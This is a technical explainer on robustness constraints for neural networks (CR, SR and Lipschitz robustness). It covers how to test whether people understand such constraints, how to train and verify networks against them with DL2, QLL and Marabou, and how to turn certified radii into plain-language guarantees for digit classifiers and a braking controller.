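Each participant sees one of three constraints, all with ε set to 0.1. CR requires the network to answer 7. SR allows each probability to change by at most 5 percentage points. LR sets L to 0.5, which gives the same 5-point limit for a pixel change of 0.1. Because SR and LR have the same limit at the edge of the ball, a difference in their scores won't come from one being looser there.

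Participants should see the version of the constraint they would use in practice, whether that is a formula, Vehicle code or an English sentence. It should define the distances and stay visible while they answer. The instructions should ask people to apply only this constraint and to answer "allowed" if it doesn't cover the case.

| Change to the image | New probabilities | CR | SR | LR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
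| Largest pixel change 0.1 | 7: 50%, 9: 44% | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Largest pixel change 0.1 | 7: 46%, 9: 48% | Violation | Allowed | Allowed |
| Largest pixel change 0.1 | 7: 80%, 9: 14% | Allowed | Violation | Violation |
| Largest pixel change 0.02 | 7: 52%, 9: 42% | Allowed | Allowed | Violation |
| One pixel changes by 0.3, the rest stay the same | 7: 10%, 9: 84% | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
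| Every pixel changes by 0.1 | 7: 19%, 9: 75% | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| Another person's 7, with some pixels differing by 0.9 | 7: 4%, 9: 90% | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Largest pixel change 0.05 | 7: 38%, 9: 56% | Violation | Violation | Violation |

Several of these cases are meant to catch particular misreadings. The constraint covers a change of 0.1 to all 784 pixels but not a change of 0.3 to a single pixel. Someone who judges the size of a change by how many pixels it affects will probably get both cases wrong. Someone who calls the other person's 7 a violation probably thinks the constraint covers every image of a 7.

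The case with a pixel change of 0.02 tests whether participants understand what LR adds to SR. LR allows the probabilities to change by at most 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, or 1 percentage point, but they change by 4 points. Participants should have a calculator, so that a mistake is less likely to be an arithmetic error.

Judging what a constraint guarantees is still harder than judging cases, and people in the capture-the-flag experiment did badly at it. In the next questions, people therefore judge whether a claim is true of every network that satisfies the constraint around the image of a 7.

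| Claim | CR | SR | LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network labels the original image correctly | Yes | No | No |
| Every altered image within the limit gets the same label | Yes | No | No |
| No change within the limit moves any probability by more than 5 points from its original value | No | Yes | Yes |
| No change of up to 0.02 per pixel moves any probability by more than 1 point from its original value | No | No | Yes |
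| Any two altered images within the limit have probabilities within 5 points of each other | No | No | No |
| The network labels other images of a 7 correctly | No | No | No |

Anyone who answers "no" should also have to describe a counterexample. For the first claim, a reader of SR could describe a network that is certain every image is a 3. For the fifth, a reader of SR or LR could describe one altered image that raises a probability by 5 points and another that lowers it by 5, so the two probabilities differ by 10 points. Having to look for a counterexample may also discourage people from approving a claim just because they thought of one network that satisfies it.

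The braking controller needs its own questions because L may be easier to understand in points per metre. In these questions, the pressure at 20 metres is 40%. SR allows the pressure to change by 5 points within half a metre, and LR allows it to change by 10 points per metre over the same range.

| Distance and brake pressure | SR | LR |
|---|---|---|
| 43% at 20.4 metres | Allowed | Allowed |
| 44% at 20.1 metres | Allowed | Violation |
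| 46% at 19.7 metres | Violation | Violation |
| 34% at 20.3 metres | Violation | Violation |
| 70% at 21 metres | Allowed | Allowed |
| 44% at 20.4 metres and 35% at 20.5 metres | Allowed | Allowed |

Readers who call the last case a violation probably think the constraint compares neighbouring readings with each other rather than with the reading at 20 metres. Readers who allow 34% at 20.3 metres may think the constraint limits only increases in pressure.

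The designer should then ask brake engineers separately whether each case would be acceptable in a real car. This question has no answer key. If engineers correctly say that SR allows 44% at 20.1 metres but consider such a sudden change unsafe, they have understood the constraint and found it too weak. Including this answer in the comprehension score would count their objection as a mistake.

### Scoring the test

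Counting correct answers would reward people who approve everything. In the digit cases, someone who always answers "allowed" gets five out of eight right for CR and SR, but only four for LR. If everyone answered this way, LR would look harder to understand even though nobody had read the constraints.

The designer can't solve this by choosing a set of cases with equal numbers of allowed cases and violations for both SR and LR. Because LR implies SR with these parameters, any case that distinguishes them is an extra violation of LR. A better solution is to score the two kinds of case separately and take the average:

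score = ½ × (share of allowed cases judged correctly + share of violations judged correctly)

Someone who always gives the same answer, whether "allowed" or "violation", now scores 50% on every constraint. The designer should also report the two shares separately, because wrongly approving a violation may be much more serious than wrongly rejecting an allowed case. The same method works for the claims in the second table, with "yes" and "no" in place of "allowed" and "violation".

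Scores are easier to compare if the study asks the same questions about every constraint. A pilot can identify confusing questions, but the designer should remove or rewrite them for all three constraints, unlike in the fairness study. Recording how long people take and how confident they are also helps, since two constraints with the same score may require different amounts of effort, and confident mistakes are harder to catch. People who fail the practice questions should stay in the results, because they may be the readers who find the constraint too difficult.

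After the last question, participants should explain the constraint in their own words without looking at it. In the fairness study, people who explained the rule correctly scored 83% on the other questions, compared with 52% for those who explained it incorrectly. The designer should also ask participants whether they applied only the constraint or relied partly on their own ideas.

Comparing the three constraints reliably would take about 189 people, or 63 per constraint. That is enough to detect a 10-point difference between two constraints if scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, as in the first capture-the-flag experiment. The estimate assumes a 5% significance level, an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and no correction for multiple comparisons. If readers score highest with CR and lowest with LR on the digit questions, the original ratings were right about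 those readers. If readers do as well with LR as with SR on the braking questions, LR's low rating should not apply to that controller.

Few designers can recruit 63 brake engineers, but they can improve a constraint with far fewer. They could ask five engineers to think aloud while answering, fix whatever confuses them, and try the new version on five others. Such a small group can't show that SR is easier than LR in general, but it may reveal that engineers wrongly think the constraint applies at 21 metres.

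## Training and verifying a network against the constraint

Even when people understand a constraint, the designer still needs a network that satisfies it, and ordinary training rarely produces one. When Casadio and colleagues trained two networks this way, CR held in the regions surrounding 1.5% of test images for one and 0.5% for the other. Engineers therefore train the network against the constraint before running the verifier. Casadio and colleagues concluded that stronger constraints are harder to satisfy but better to train with, and if they are right, designers have a reason to accept a constraint that few people can read.

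### How a formula becomes a penalty

Training changes a network's weights in small steps, each meant to reduce a number called the loss. The loss usually measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones. A differentiable logic is a set of rules for translating a formula into an extra loss, or penalty, that grows as the network violates the formula more badly. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, proposed one of the first such logics designed for neural networks. These are its main rules:

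| Formula | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(a − b, 0) |
| A and B | Penalty of A + penalty of B |
| A or B | Penalty of A × penalty of B |

Penalties are never negative, so a sum of two penalties is zero only if both are zero, and a product is zero if either is zero. The penalty for the whole formula is therefore zero exactly when the formula is true.

"For every x" needs different treatment, because no program can add up the penalties for all the inputs in a ball. A search program looks for one input in the ball that violates the constraint, and training uses the penalty for that input. The usual search method, projected gradient descent (PGD), moves the input in small steps that make the violation worse and returns it to the nearest point of the ball whenever a step goes outside. The training program then adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty on that input, and the search starts again.

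Suppose the brake pressure is 40% at 20 metres, and the search finds that it is 47% at 19.6 metres. If SR allows a change of 5 points, the penalty is 7 − 5 = 2. If LR has an L of 10, it allows only 10 × 0.4 = 4 points for a 0.4-metre change, so the penalty is 7 − 4 = 3. A penalty of zero would not prove that the controller satisfies either constraint, since the search may have missed a worse reading.

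### Whether CR can be a penalty

The "arg max" in CR gives training no slope to follow. If the network scores an altered 7 slightly higher as a 1, a tiny change to the weights usually leaves the answer at 1, with no sign of whether the change helped. Casadio and colleagues conclude that CR cannot serve as a penalty, and use SCR in its place:

max(η − f(x)_y, 0)

If η is 0.52 and the network gives 7 a probability of 0.40, the penalty is 0.12. Any change to the weights that raises this probability reduces the penalty.

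But the obstacle comes from the notation, because CR can also be written as a list of nine comparisons, each of which DL2 can translate. If the scores are 2.0 for 7, 2.5 for 1 and 2.2 for 9, with the rest below 2.0, the penalty is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Fischer and colleagues use the same list in DL2's query language, which searches for inputs that meet a condition.

Instead of trying this, Casadio and colleagues imitated CR by adding two altered copies of each image to the training set. The resulting small networks were even less resistant to attacks than ordinary ones. This result is evidence against training on extra images rather than against CR itself.

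### Three measures of success

Casadio and colleagues define three ways to measure how well a network meets a constraint:

- **Constraint satisfaction** is the share of images around which the constraint holds for every input in the ball. Measuring it requires a verifier.
- **Constraint security** is the share of images for which an attack such as PGD fails to find a violation.
- **Constraint accuracy** is the average share of randomly chosen inputs in each ball that meet the constraint.

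Security is at least as high as satisfaction on the same images, because an attack cannot find a violation that doesn't exist. It can be much higher if the attack is weak. Constraint accuracy was 100% for SR and over 98% for SCR, results that Casadio and colleagues considered too favourable to be worth discussing in detail. The names are not standard. Fischer and colleagues use "constraint accuracy" for what Casadio and colleagues call security, so a figure of 99.9% in the DL2 paper means only that an attack usually failed.

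### What Casadio and colleagues found

For the verification experiment, Casadio and colleagues used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothes, and a reduced set of German traffic signs with ten classes. They trained four networks on each, one normally and the other three with an added DL2 penalty for SCR, SR and LR respectively. Each network had only 30 hidden nodes, to make verification feasible. They used Marabou to measure constraint satisfaction on 200 test images from each set.

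| Penalty used in training | Clothes: CR | Clothes: SR | Clothes: LR | Signs: CR | Signs: SR | Signs: LR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| SCR | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SR | 2.0% | 65.8% | 0% | 3.0% | 24.0% | 0% |
| LR | 34.0% | 100% | 0% | 4.5% | 97.0% | 0% |

(65.8% of 200 is not a whole number of images, so that entry probably has a different total.)

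Networks trained for Lipschitz robustness (LR) satisfied standard robustness (SR) far more often than networks trained for SR itself. None of the networks satisfied LR around any image. Casadio and colleagues therefore recommend training for LR when the goal is to verify SR.

### Was it the form of LR, or a tighter limit?

The LR and SR penalties differed in both form and tightness. LR allowed the output to change by at most 1, while SR allowed a change of up to 10. The verifier then tested both kinds of network with the limit of 10.

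Suppose the search finds an input at the edge of the ball where the output has changed by 12. The SR penalty is 2 and the LR penalty is 11. If training reduces the change to 8, the SR penalty disappears but the LR penalty is still 7. SR training stops reducing the change once the search can't find one above 10, which leaves no margin if Marabou finds a worse input than PGD did. LR training continues until the change is down to 1.

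Casadio and colleagues could have separated the two effects by training a network for SR with δ at 1, or for LR with L at 100, and testing it with δ at 10 like the others. Without that comparison, their result supports training for a tighter limit than the one to be verified, but it doesn't show that the limit has to take the form of LR.

The 0% scores for LR may have the same cause. A network whose output changes by 5 at the edge of the ball satisfies SR but violates LR at these parameter values. The same network can therefore score 100% on SR and 0% on LR, even if LR would not be unusually hard to satisfy with a larger L.

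The zeros could also come from the query. A counterexample to LR is an input whose output differs from the original image's output by more than 10 times the distance between the two inputs. The vancomycin researchers found that Marabou cannot handle "more than", only "at least". A query written with "at least" would count the original image as a counterexample for any network, because its distance and change in output are both 0, and 0 is at least 10 × 0. If Casadio and colleagues wrote their query this way, the zeros are not evidence about the networks. They also describe LR as not yet feasible for verifiers such as Marabou, so the verifier may have caused some of the failures.

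### SCR without probabilities

The SCR results have a different problem because SCR doesn't imply CR on the clamped scores these networks produced. An engineer could add 5 to all ten scores and satisfy SCR on many more images without changing any labels, so training for SCR didn't necessarily make the labels more stable.

Compared with ordinary training, SCR training barely raised CR satisfaction, from 3 images to 4 for clothes and from 1 to 2 for signs. One extra image out of 200 is too small a difference to confirm that training with a stronger constraint helps with a weaker one, although Casadio and colleagues present it as confirmation.

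LR training did much more for CR, which was proved to hold around each of 68 clothing images and 9 traffic sign images. Casadio and colleagues note that this improvement doesn't follow from their theory. It is still plausible, because scores that move less are less likely to change order. Even for the best of these networks, CR remained unproved for two-thirds of the clothing images and over 95% of the traffic sign images.

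### Newer penalties

Researchers have since proposed other translations of the same formulas. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) introduced a common language for defining these translations so that others could compare them. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) proposed a new translation, QLL, and tested it on CR, written as comparisons between scores.

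QLL differs from DL2 in what happens after the network satisfies the constraint. A DL2 penalty stops at zero, but a QLL penalty can become negative. For "A and B", QLL combines the two penalties like this:

(1/p) log(e^(pA) + e^(pB))

When p is large, this is close to the larger of the two penalties, so training concentrates on the comparison closest to failing. Suppose 7 leads 1 by 0.1 and leads 9 by 3. The DL2 penalty for these two comparisons is zero. With p at 5, the QLL penalty is about −0.1, and it falls to about −1 if the lead over 1 grows to 1. Training can therefore lower the QLL penalty by widening a narrow lead that an unseen change to the image might reverse.

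The next table shows averages over five training runs on digit images, with ε at 0.2. Gödel logic, the third translation in the table, gives "A and B" the truth value of whichever part is less true. Each Marabou check had a time limit of 30 seconds.

| Penalty | Original images labelled correctly | Attack found no violation | CR proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
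| DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| Gödel logic | 97.5% | 94.7% | 0% | 0.4% |
| QLL | 96.1% | 67.7% | 46.0% | 30.0% |

The network trained with Gödel logic looked the most robust under attack, but Marabou found counterexamples for almost every image it checked. A designer who measured only constraint security would therefore have chosen the wrong network. The attack follows the slope of the penalty, so it probably missed these counterexamples because it got stuck where the penalty was flat.

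QLL's 46% is an average across runs, with a standard deviation of 23 points. Flinkow and colleagues say they cannot fully explain why QLL works better, and they describe their experiments as demonstrations rather than realistic applications. Even so, their results show that designers can use QLL to train a network directly for the constraint with the highest interpretability rating, and can sometimes prove that the network satisfies it.

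They also tested SCR on digits, with ε at 0.1 and a threshold on the raw score. Marabou proved SCR for 24% of images after training with DL2 and 93% after training with QLL. SCR contains only one comparison, so the two translations differ only in whether the penalty stops at zero. The older experiment used DL2 throughout, and its SR penalty had already reached zero for changes where the LR penalty was still active, so part of LR's advantage may have come from a weakness in DL2.

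A designer must also make sure training and verification use the same constraint. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* reports mismatches between the two even for simple robustness constraints. Vehicle reduces this risk by compiling one specification into both a training penalty and a verifier query.

### A drone trained for LR but verified for SR

The gliding-drone study shows what can happen when the tools can't express the constraint a designer trained for. Kessler and colleagues trained a controller for LR by searching around each training point for the steepest change in the output and adding that steepness to the loss. They then verified a fixed limit on the output, L/ε, which is a form of SR. If we ignore L and read the results simply as SR on the rescaled inputs, they look like this:

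| Largest input change (ε) | Largest output change (δ) | Proved after ordinary training | Proved after LR training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 17.0% | 23.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | Timed out | 92.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | Timed out | 13.6% |

LR training helped slightly with the smaller balls. With the larger balls, Marabou timed out before checking 100 points on the ordinary network but finished on the LR-trained network, so LR training may also have made verification easier. The timeout occurred even though the controller had only 11 hidden nodes, which shows how quickly the work of verification can grow.

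Two of these figures appear inconsistent. The ordinary network met the 0.1 limit at 96.1% of points when ε was 0.0001, but the table gives 98.5% for a ball ten times larger. The larger ball contains the smaller one, so both figures can't be right for the same set of points. The Vehicle listing, as printed, limits how far the output may fall but not how far it may rise.

Linear reasoning can handle LR itself. Suppose we measure distance by the largest change in any one input. An upward violation of LR is an input where the output has risen by more than L times the change in each of the drone's six inputs. Each change can be positive or negative, so this takes 12 linear comparisons. A second search covers falls in the output. The verifier would have to accept conditions that relate inputs to outputs, and the designer would have to keep it from reporting the original input as a counterexample.

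### Building LR into the network

A designer can avoid this search by building a network that cannot violate LR. For an ordinary network, multiplying the layers' stretching factors usually gives an L far too large to be useful. Networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds limit these factors by design. If every layer has a factor of at most 1, the network's factor is also at most 1.

*Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial from October 2026, describes three ways to limit how much a network's layers stretch distances. The first adds a penalty for weights that stretch distances, but this gets only close to the intended limit. The second passes the weights through a calculation that always brings the stretch factor down to 1 or less. For example, if a layer can stretch distances by a factor of 3, dividing all its weights by 3 makes the factor 1. The third restricts each training step so that the weights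 never leave the permitted set.

This is simple for the braking controller. Suppose g is a network with an L of 1, and its input is the distance divided by 200. The controller

f(d) = 800 × g(d/200)

has an L of 800/200 = 4 percentage points per metre, whatever weights training chooses for g.

This guarantee is stronger than LR around one reading because it covers every pair of distances. A built-in L of 10 would rule out the 9-point drop over 10 centimetres that LR around 20 metres allows. The stronger constraint needs no verifier, and here it is also likely to be easier to understand because it matches what a brake engineer would expect LR to mean.

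Built-in bounds suit the digit classifier less well because most use Euclidean distance, while the classifier's ball limits the change in each pixel. If all 784 pixels change by 0.1, the Euclidean distance is 2.8, so a network with an L of 1 may change its scores by up to 2.8. That may be enough to change the label if the top two scores are close. Engineers therefore also train these networks to keep a wide margin between the top two scores, so that an image can move farther before its label might change.

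Standard attention layers, which are used in transformers, the networks behind most current language models, have no finite L. According to the tutorial, no transformer is known to have guarantees comparable to those of networks built for images. The program that calculates the guarantee can also be wrong. In one demonstration, the original software for globally robust networks certified 98.42% of digit test images within a Euclidean distance of 1.58, but an attack found more counterexamples than those certificates allowed. A common method for estimating a layer's stretching factor approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives an L that is too small, which overstates the guarantee.

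### What strength costs now

The table compares networks' accuracy on unaltered images with and without a penalty. Fischer and colleagues used a Lipschitz constraint that is stricter than LR in one respect, because it compares inputs from the balls around two different images.

| Study | Images | Constraint | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues | Digits | Lipschitz | 99.6% | 99.6% |
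| Fischer and colleagues | Clothes | Lipschitz | 92.8% | 81.1% |
| Fischer and colleagues | Clothes | Similar to SCR | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| Fischer and colleagues | Colour photographs | Lipschitz | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Casadio and colleagues | Clothes | LR | 88.2% | 86.6% |
| Casadio and colleagues | Traffic signs | LR | 92.4% | 93.1% |
| Flinkow and colleagues (QLL) | Digits | CR | 97.6% | 96.1% |

Lipschitz constraints reduced accuracy by nearly 12 points in one case and not at all in others, so logical strength alone does not predict the loss of accuracy. The values of ε and L, the images and the training method all differ between these experiments. Casadio and colleagues also measured accuracy on networks with 100 hidden nodes but verified 30-node networks, so their figures don't show how much accuracy is lost to obtain the proofs.

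The trade-off is more direct with built-in bounds, because training settings that enlarge the guaranteed distance tend to lower ordinary accuracy. More training data helps. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, one study of small colour photographs found that doubling the training set raised the share of images both correctly labelled and certified by about 5%. Each further gain of that size takes another doubling.

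The amount of computation needed depends mainly on whether the work happens during training or afterwards. In the DL2 experiments, each pass through the training data took roughly ten times as long when the program searched for violations in a ball. Verifying the finished network takes further computation for each image, and with QLL it left 30% of digits undecided after 30 seconds each. A built-in bound adds computation to training, but afterwards one ordinary run of the network is enough to calculate a guarantee for an image.

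A designer who wants CR for a digit classifier can train for it directly, widen the margins, and accept that CR will remain unproven for some images. Building L into the braking controller need not reduce accuracy, provided L is at least as large as the steepest response the task requires.

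## Deriving a simple statement from a stronger constraint

Engineers can verify one constraint and give the network's users a simpler statement that follows from it. If LR holds around an image, a short calculation can often produce a statement such as "the answer stays 7 if no pixel changes by more than a tenth of the range from black to white". This statement is close to CR, which Casadio and colleagues rated the easiest constraint to interpret, but it is derived from a proof of LR.

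LR alone doesn't imply CR, since a network that classifies every image as a 3 satisfies LR. The calculation also needs the network's output on the original image, which requires running the network only once.

### From a limit on scores to a fixed answer

The argument is simplest for SR when output distance is the largest change in any one score. Suppose the network gives 7 the highest score on the original image and 9 the second highest. At worst, the score for 7 falls by δ and the score for 9 rises by δ, so 7 stays ahead if the original gap between them is larger than 2δ. The other eight digits' scores started no higher than the score for 9, so they can't overtake 7 either.

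Under LR, the limit depends on how far the input has moved. At distance d from the original image, each score can move by at most Ld, so the gap shrinks by at most 2Ld. The answer therefore can't change as long as

2Ld < margin, which means d < margin / (2L)

This works only inside the ball, because LR doesn't limit the output anywhere else. The certified radius, a distance within which the decision provably stays the same, is therefore margin/(2L) or ε, whichever is smaller. (At exactly margin/(2L) the two scores could tie.)

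LR around a single input is enough for this argument, because the argument only compares an altered image with the original. The weakness that allowed the brake pressure to drop 9 points between two neighbouring readings does not affect it.

LR also gives more information than SR about uncertain images. If an image's margin is below 2δ, SR doesn't guarantee the answer at any distance, but LR still guarantees it for small enough changes.

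### Where the argument comes from

The idea of turning L into a safe distance predates research on adversarial images. In *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004) interpreted 1/L as the margin by which a classifier separates its training examples.

The guarantee for a single input goes back to *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017), which describes its guarantee as the first of its kind. For each rival class, Hein and Andriushchenko divide the gap between the predicted class's score and the rival's by the fastest rate at which that gap can change within a ball around the input. The guaranteed distance is the smallest of these results or the radius of the ball, whichever is smaller.

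Their version can guarantee a larger distance than margin/(2L), because the simpler formula allows for two scores moving in opposite directions even when they move together. For example, if darkening an image lowers the scores for 7 and 9 equally, the gap between them doesn't change. Their proof required smooth score functions, which excludes ReLU networks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) extended it to any classifier with a Lipschitz constant.

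*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) applies the argument to deep networks using Euclidean distance, which replaces the 2 in the formula with √2, or about 1.41. Euclidean distance limits the changes in the two scores jointly, so if the score for 7 falls by the full amount allowed, the score for 9 can't rise at all. The gap shrinks most when the score for 7 falls and the score for 9 rises by about 71% of that amount each.

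*Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2021) gives the version with 2 for networks designed to have L = 1 when distance is the largest change in any pixel. According to *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), L and the margin alone cannot guarantee a distance larger than margin/(2L), because for some functions the scores tie at that distance.

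Researchers still use the argument to certify networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds. It is the main theorem of *Lipschitz Thinking*, which gives a general formula covering both the 2 and the √2.

### Two images of a 7

Suppose the digit classifier satisfies LR with ε = 0.1 and L = 2 around both a clear and an untidy image of a 7.

| Probabilities | Margin | Margin / (2L) | Certified radius | Grey levels (out of 255) |
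|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7: 85%, 9: 10% | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.1 | 25 |
| 7: 51%, 9: 49% | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 1 |

For the clear image, the margin would be large enough for a radius of 0.1875, but the engineers proved LR only up to 0.1. (If L were built into the network, it would hold everywhere, and the radius would be 0.1875.) The designer can tell people:

"The network classifies this image as a 7. It will still do so if no pixel's brightness changes by more than a tenth of the range from black to white."

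For the untidy image, a change of 0.005 could move both probabilities by 1 point and produce a tie at 50%. The designer can say:

"The network classifies this image as a 7 by a narrow margin. We can guarantee this answer only if no pixel changes by more than one grey level out of 255."

The second sentence shouldn't claim that larger changes will alter the answer, because 0.005 is only the largest distance the proof covers. The true limit can be much larger, so a small certified radius can result from either a weak proof or a fragile network. Using a small network for 28-by-28-pixel images, Tsuzuku and colleagues compared the guaranteed distance with the size of the change an attack needed to alter the answer. After ordinary training, the median guaranteed distance was 0.012 and the median attack size was 0.97, about 80 times larger. For a network trained with their method, the typical ratio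 was only 1.72.

The margin and L must also refer to the same outputs. Tsuzuku and colleagues use the raw scores, which works because softmax doesn't change which class scores highest. But a designer who takes the margin from the raw scores and L from the probabilities gets the wrong radius. For the untidy image, the raw scores differ by about 0.04, which would give a radius of 0.01, twice the proven radius.

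### Choosing L to fit the sentence

A designer who can't judge what L should be for digits can start from the simple statement people need, such as that the answer must stay the same under input changes of up to 0.1. The margin then has to be larger than 2 × L × 0.1, which is 0.4 when L is 2. For an image with a margin of 0.75, any L below 3.75 is small enough.

Tsuzuku and colleagues use this idea in training. The designer specifies a distance, and the training program increases the margins until they are large enough for that distance, given the network's current L. The distance is in the same units as ε, and they call it easy to interpret. It can't be arbitrarily large, because the best way to satisfy an extreme requirement is to give every image the same output.

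The proof still uses L, but only the engineers have to work with L. LR's low interpretability rating therefore matters less for everyone else, as long as the sentence they read doesn't mislead them.

### Confidence can still change

The sentence about the clear image leaves out LR's limit on confidence. At the edge of the ball, LR allows the probability of a 7 to fall from 85% to 65%. In the mail-sorting example, where a clerk handles answers with confidence below 80%, a small smudge could send this letter to the clerk even though the answer is still 7. Someone who read only that the answer was stable wouldn't expect this.

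The designer can derive a second distance from the same constraint. The probability can fall by 5 points before it reaches 80%, and with L at 2 this takes a change of at least

0.05 / 2 = 0.025

Only one score is compared with the fixed 80% threshold, so L doesn't need to be doubled. The sentence could then be "The answer stays 7 for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, and the machine won't send the letter to a clerk for changes of up to 0.025."

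This calculation also works for the braking controller, which has no classes. Suppose a warning light comes on when the brake pressure reaches 60%, the pressure at the true distance is 59%, and L is 4 points per metre. The light then stays off as long as the sensor's error is less than 25 centimetres. A driver can understand this guarantee without knowing what L is.

### A stable answer can be wrong

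The derivation does not check whether the image shows a 7. If the network classifies an image of a 1 as a 7 with 85% probability and assigns 10% to 9, the margin is again 0.75 and the certified radius 0.1. *Lipschitz Thinking* explains that the guarantee in such a case is only that the network remains confidently wrong.

A sentence such as "the network reliably recognises this 7" would hide the difference between a stable answer and a correct one. For a test image with a known label, the designer can write "the network reads this image as a 7, which is correct". No verifier can check whether the answer for a new image is right, so the designer should write only that the answer stays the same.

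Papers also treat wrong answers differently when they report radii. Zhang and colleagues define the radius as zero if the network misclassifies the original image, while *Lipschitz Thinking* gives stable wrong answers a positive radius. Designers who quote an average radius should state which definition they used, because the second can make an inaccurate network look better.

### One image, which someone may have altered

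Writing "this image" reminds readers that the guarantee doesn't cover every 7, but the designer also has to explain what guarantee, if any, new images get. If a verifier proved LR only around test images, a new image usually has no guarantee. If L is built into the network, every new image gets its own radius, which may be tiny.

An attacker may also have altered a new image before the network receives it, another problem, which Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) consider a security risk in *Position*. Suppose someone changes a 7 by 0.2 per pixel until the network reads it as a 1 with a wide margin. The altered image can then have a certified radius of 0.1, so a user who sees "certified" may wrongly conclude that nobody has tampered with it.

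The guarantee does support a weaker statement about such an image: "If someone altered this image by no more than 0.1 per pixel before it arrived, the network would have classified the original the same way." This is true because the distance between the original and the altered image is the same in both directions. The statement is useful only if there is reason to think an attacker couldn't have changed the image by more.

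Cullen and colleagues fear that certificates will create a false sense of security, and they recommend showing them only to people with trusted access to the model. An attacker who knows the certified radius for an image knows which changes aren't worth trying. They consider the objection that partial protection is better than none, and reply that people who believe in a guarantee may neglect other precautions. This risk seems a good reason to word the guarantee carefully, but not to give up on certification.

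### "Small" depends on the distance measure

The sentence has to specify which changes it covers, for example "no pixel becomes lighter or darker by more than a tenth of the range". A shorter version, "small changes to this image don't affect the answer", would be too broad, because readers would count a slight rotation as small, and it usually falls outside the ball.

A bare radius can mislead even experts, because its meaning depends on the distance measure. The median radius that Tsuzuku and colleagues achieved with their training method was 1.02, which looks ten times larger than the 0.1 for the clear 7. But theirs is a Euclidean distance. If every one of the 784 pixels changes equally, the guarantee covers a change of only

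1.02 / √784 ≈ 0.036 per pixel

The Euclidean guarantee is stronger against changes to a single pixel, since even turning one pixel from black to white moves the image a distance of only 1. Tsuzuku and colleagues could therefore prove, for more than half of the test images, that no change to any single pixel would alter the answer. Almost anyone can understand that statement, while "a Euclidean radius of 1.02" means little to most people. The pixel guarantee of 0.1 doesn't prove the single-pixel statement, because it doesn't cover changing one pixel by 0.11.

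For text, researchers have measured distance as the number of edits. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes a method that certifies how many token edits an input can undergo without changing the network's answer, where tokens are words or pieces of words. A radius of 1 means that no single insertion, deletion or replacement of a token changes the answer. Edits are already a familiar unit, so the designer hardly needs to translate the radius.

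Readers may also need to know how a radius compares with the differences between real inputs. Cullen and colleagues point out that the region within a radius of 2 might contain all the other examples in a dataset or none. For the clear 7, the designer could add that the certified radius is about a seventh of the smallest distance between differently labelled MNIST training images.

### A fuller sentence

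With these omissions repaired, the statement about the clear 7 might be:

"The network correctly classifies this image as a 7. The classification will stay the same if no pixel becomes lighter or darker by more than a tenth of the range from black to white, although the network's confidence may fall from 85% to 65%. The guarantee applies only to this image and doesn't cover larger changes to even a single pixel, which most shifts and rotations cause."

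This statement is much longer than the formula for LR, but it has no symbols and refers only to things a reader can see or look up. Some readers don't need all of it. For example, if a machine uses only the predicted digit, the designer can leave out the confidence. The limits on which images and changes the statement covers should stay, because without them readers may rely on the network in cases that no proof covers.

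The designer should test this wording on readers the same way they would test a constraint. Cullen and colleagues suggest learning from research on privacy guarantees, which has begun to examine how people's expectations of privacy affect their behaviour.

### Showing examples of changes

Pictures can show people how large a change of 0.1 is. Tsuzuku and colleagues print pairs of original and altered images that their network provably classifies the same way. The alterations are plainly visible, so a reader can see that the guarantee isn't trivial.

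But a picture shows only one of the changes the guarantee covers, which include every pattern up to the same size. Someone who sees an image covered in faint speckles may think the guarantee applies only to speckles. The designer could show several very different covered changes, including one that lightens the whole image and one that an attack program computed to reduce the margin as much as possible.

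Examples just outside the guarantee are at least as useful. For the clear 7, these could include a copy with one pixel changed by 0.3 and a copy rotated by a few degrees. Their label should be "not covered" rather than "forbidden" or "unsafe", because the network may well classify both correctly. The pictures can't replace the sentence, since no number of examples can express "every change up to this size".

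### Reporting a percentage

Researchers usually summarise certification as the share of test images that the network labels correctly and provably keeps labelling the same way at a stated radius ε. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) counts an image for a network with a Lipschitz constant L of 1 if half the image's margin is larger than ε. Zhang and colleagues reported these shares in 2021.

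| Images | Largest change per pixel | Share certified |
|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 0.3 | 93.09% |
| Clothes (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.1 | 79.23% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.031 | 35.42% |
| Colour photographs (TinyImageNet) | 0.004 | 16.31% |

A percentage shows that a guarantee for one image may not apply to the others, and it counts only correct answers. It also lets an auditor compare two networks on the same images at the same radius. But the percentage can't be interpreted without the radius. If the test set contained only the clear 7 and the untidy 7, the designer could truthfully report that 50% of images were certified at 0.1 or that 100% were at 0.004. Reporting the percentage at several radii makes it harder for the designer to pick a flattering one.

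About 7% of the digits in the table lack a certificate, but an attack would not necessarily succeed on all of them. For some, the network's answer may never change within the radius, even though the margin is too small to prove it. The 93.09% figure also doesn't mean that any particular digit has a 93% chance of surviving an attack.

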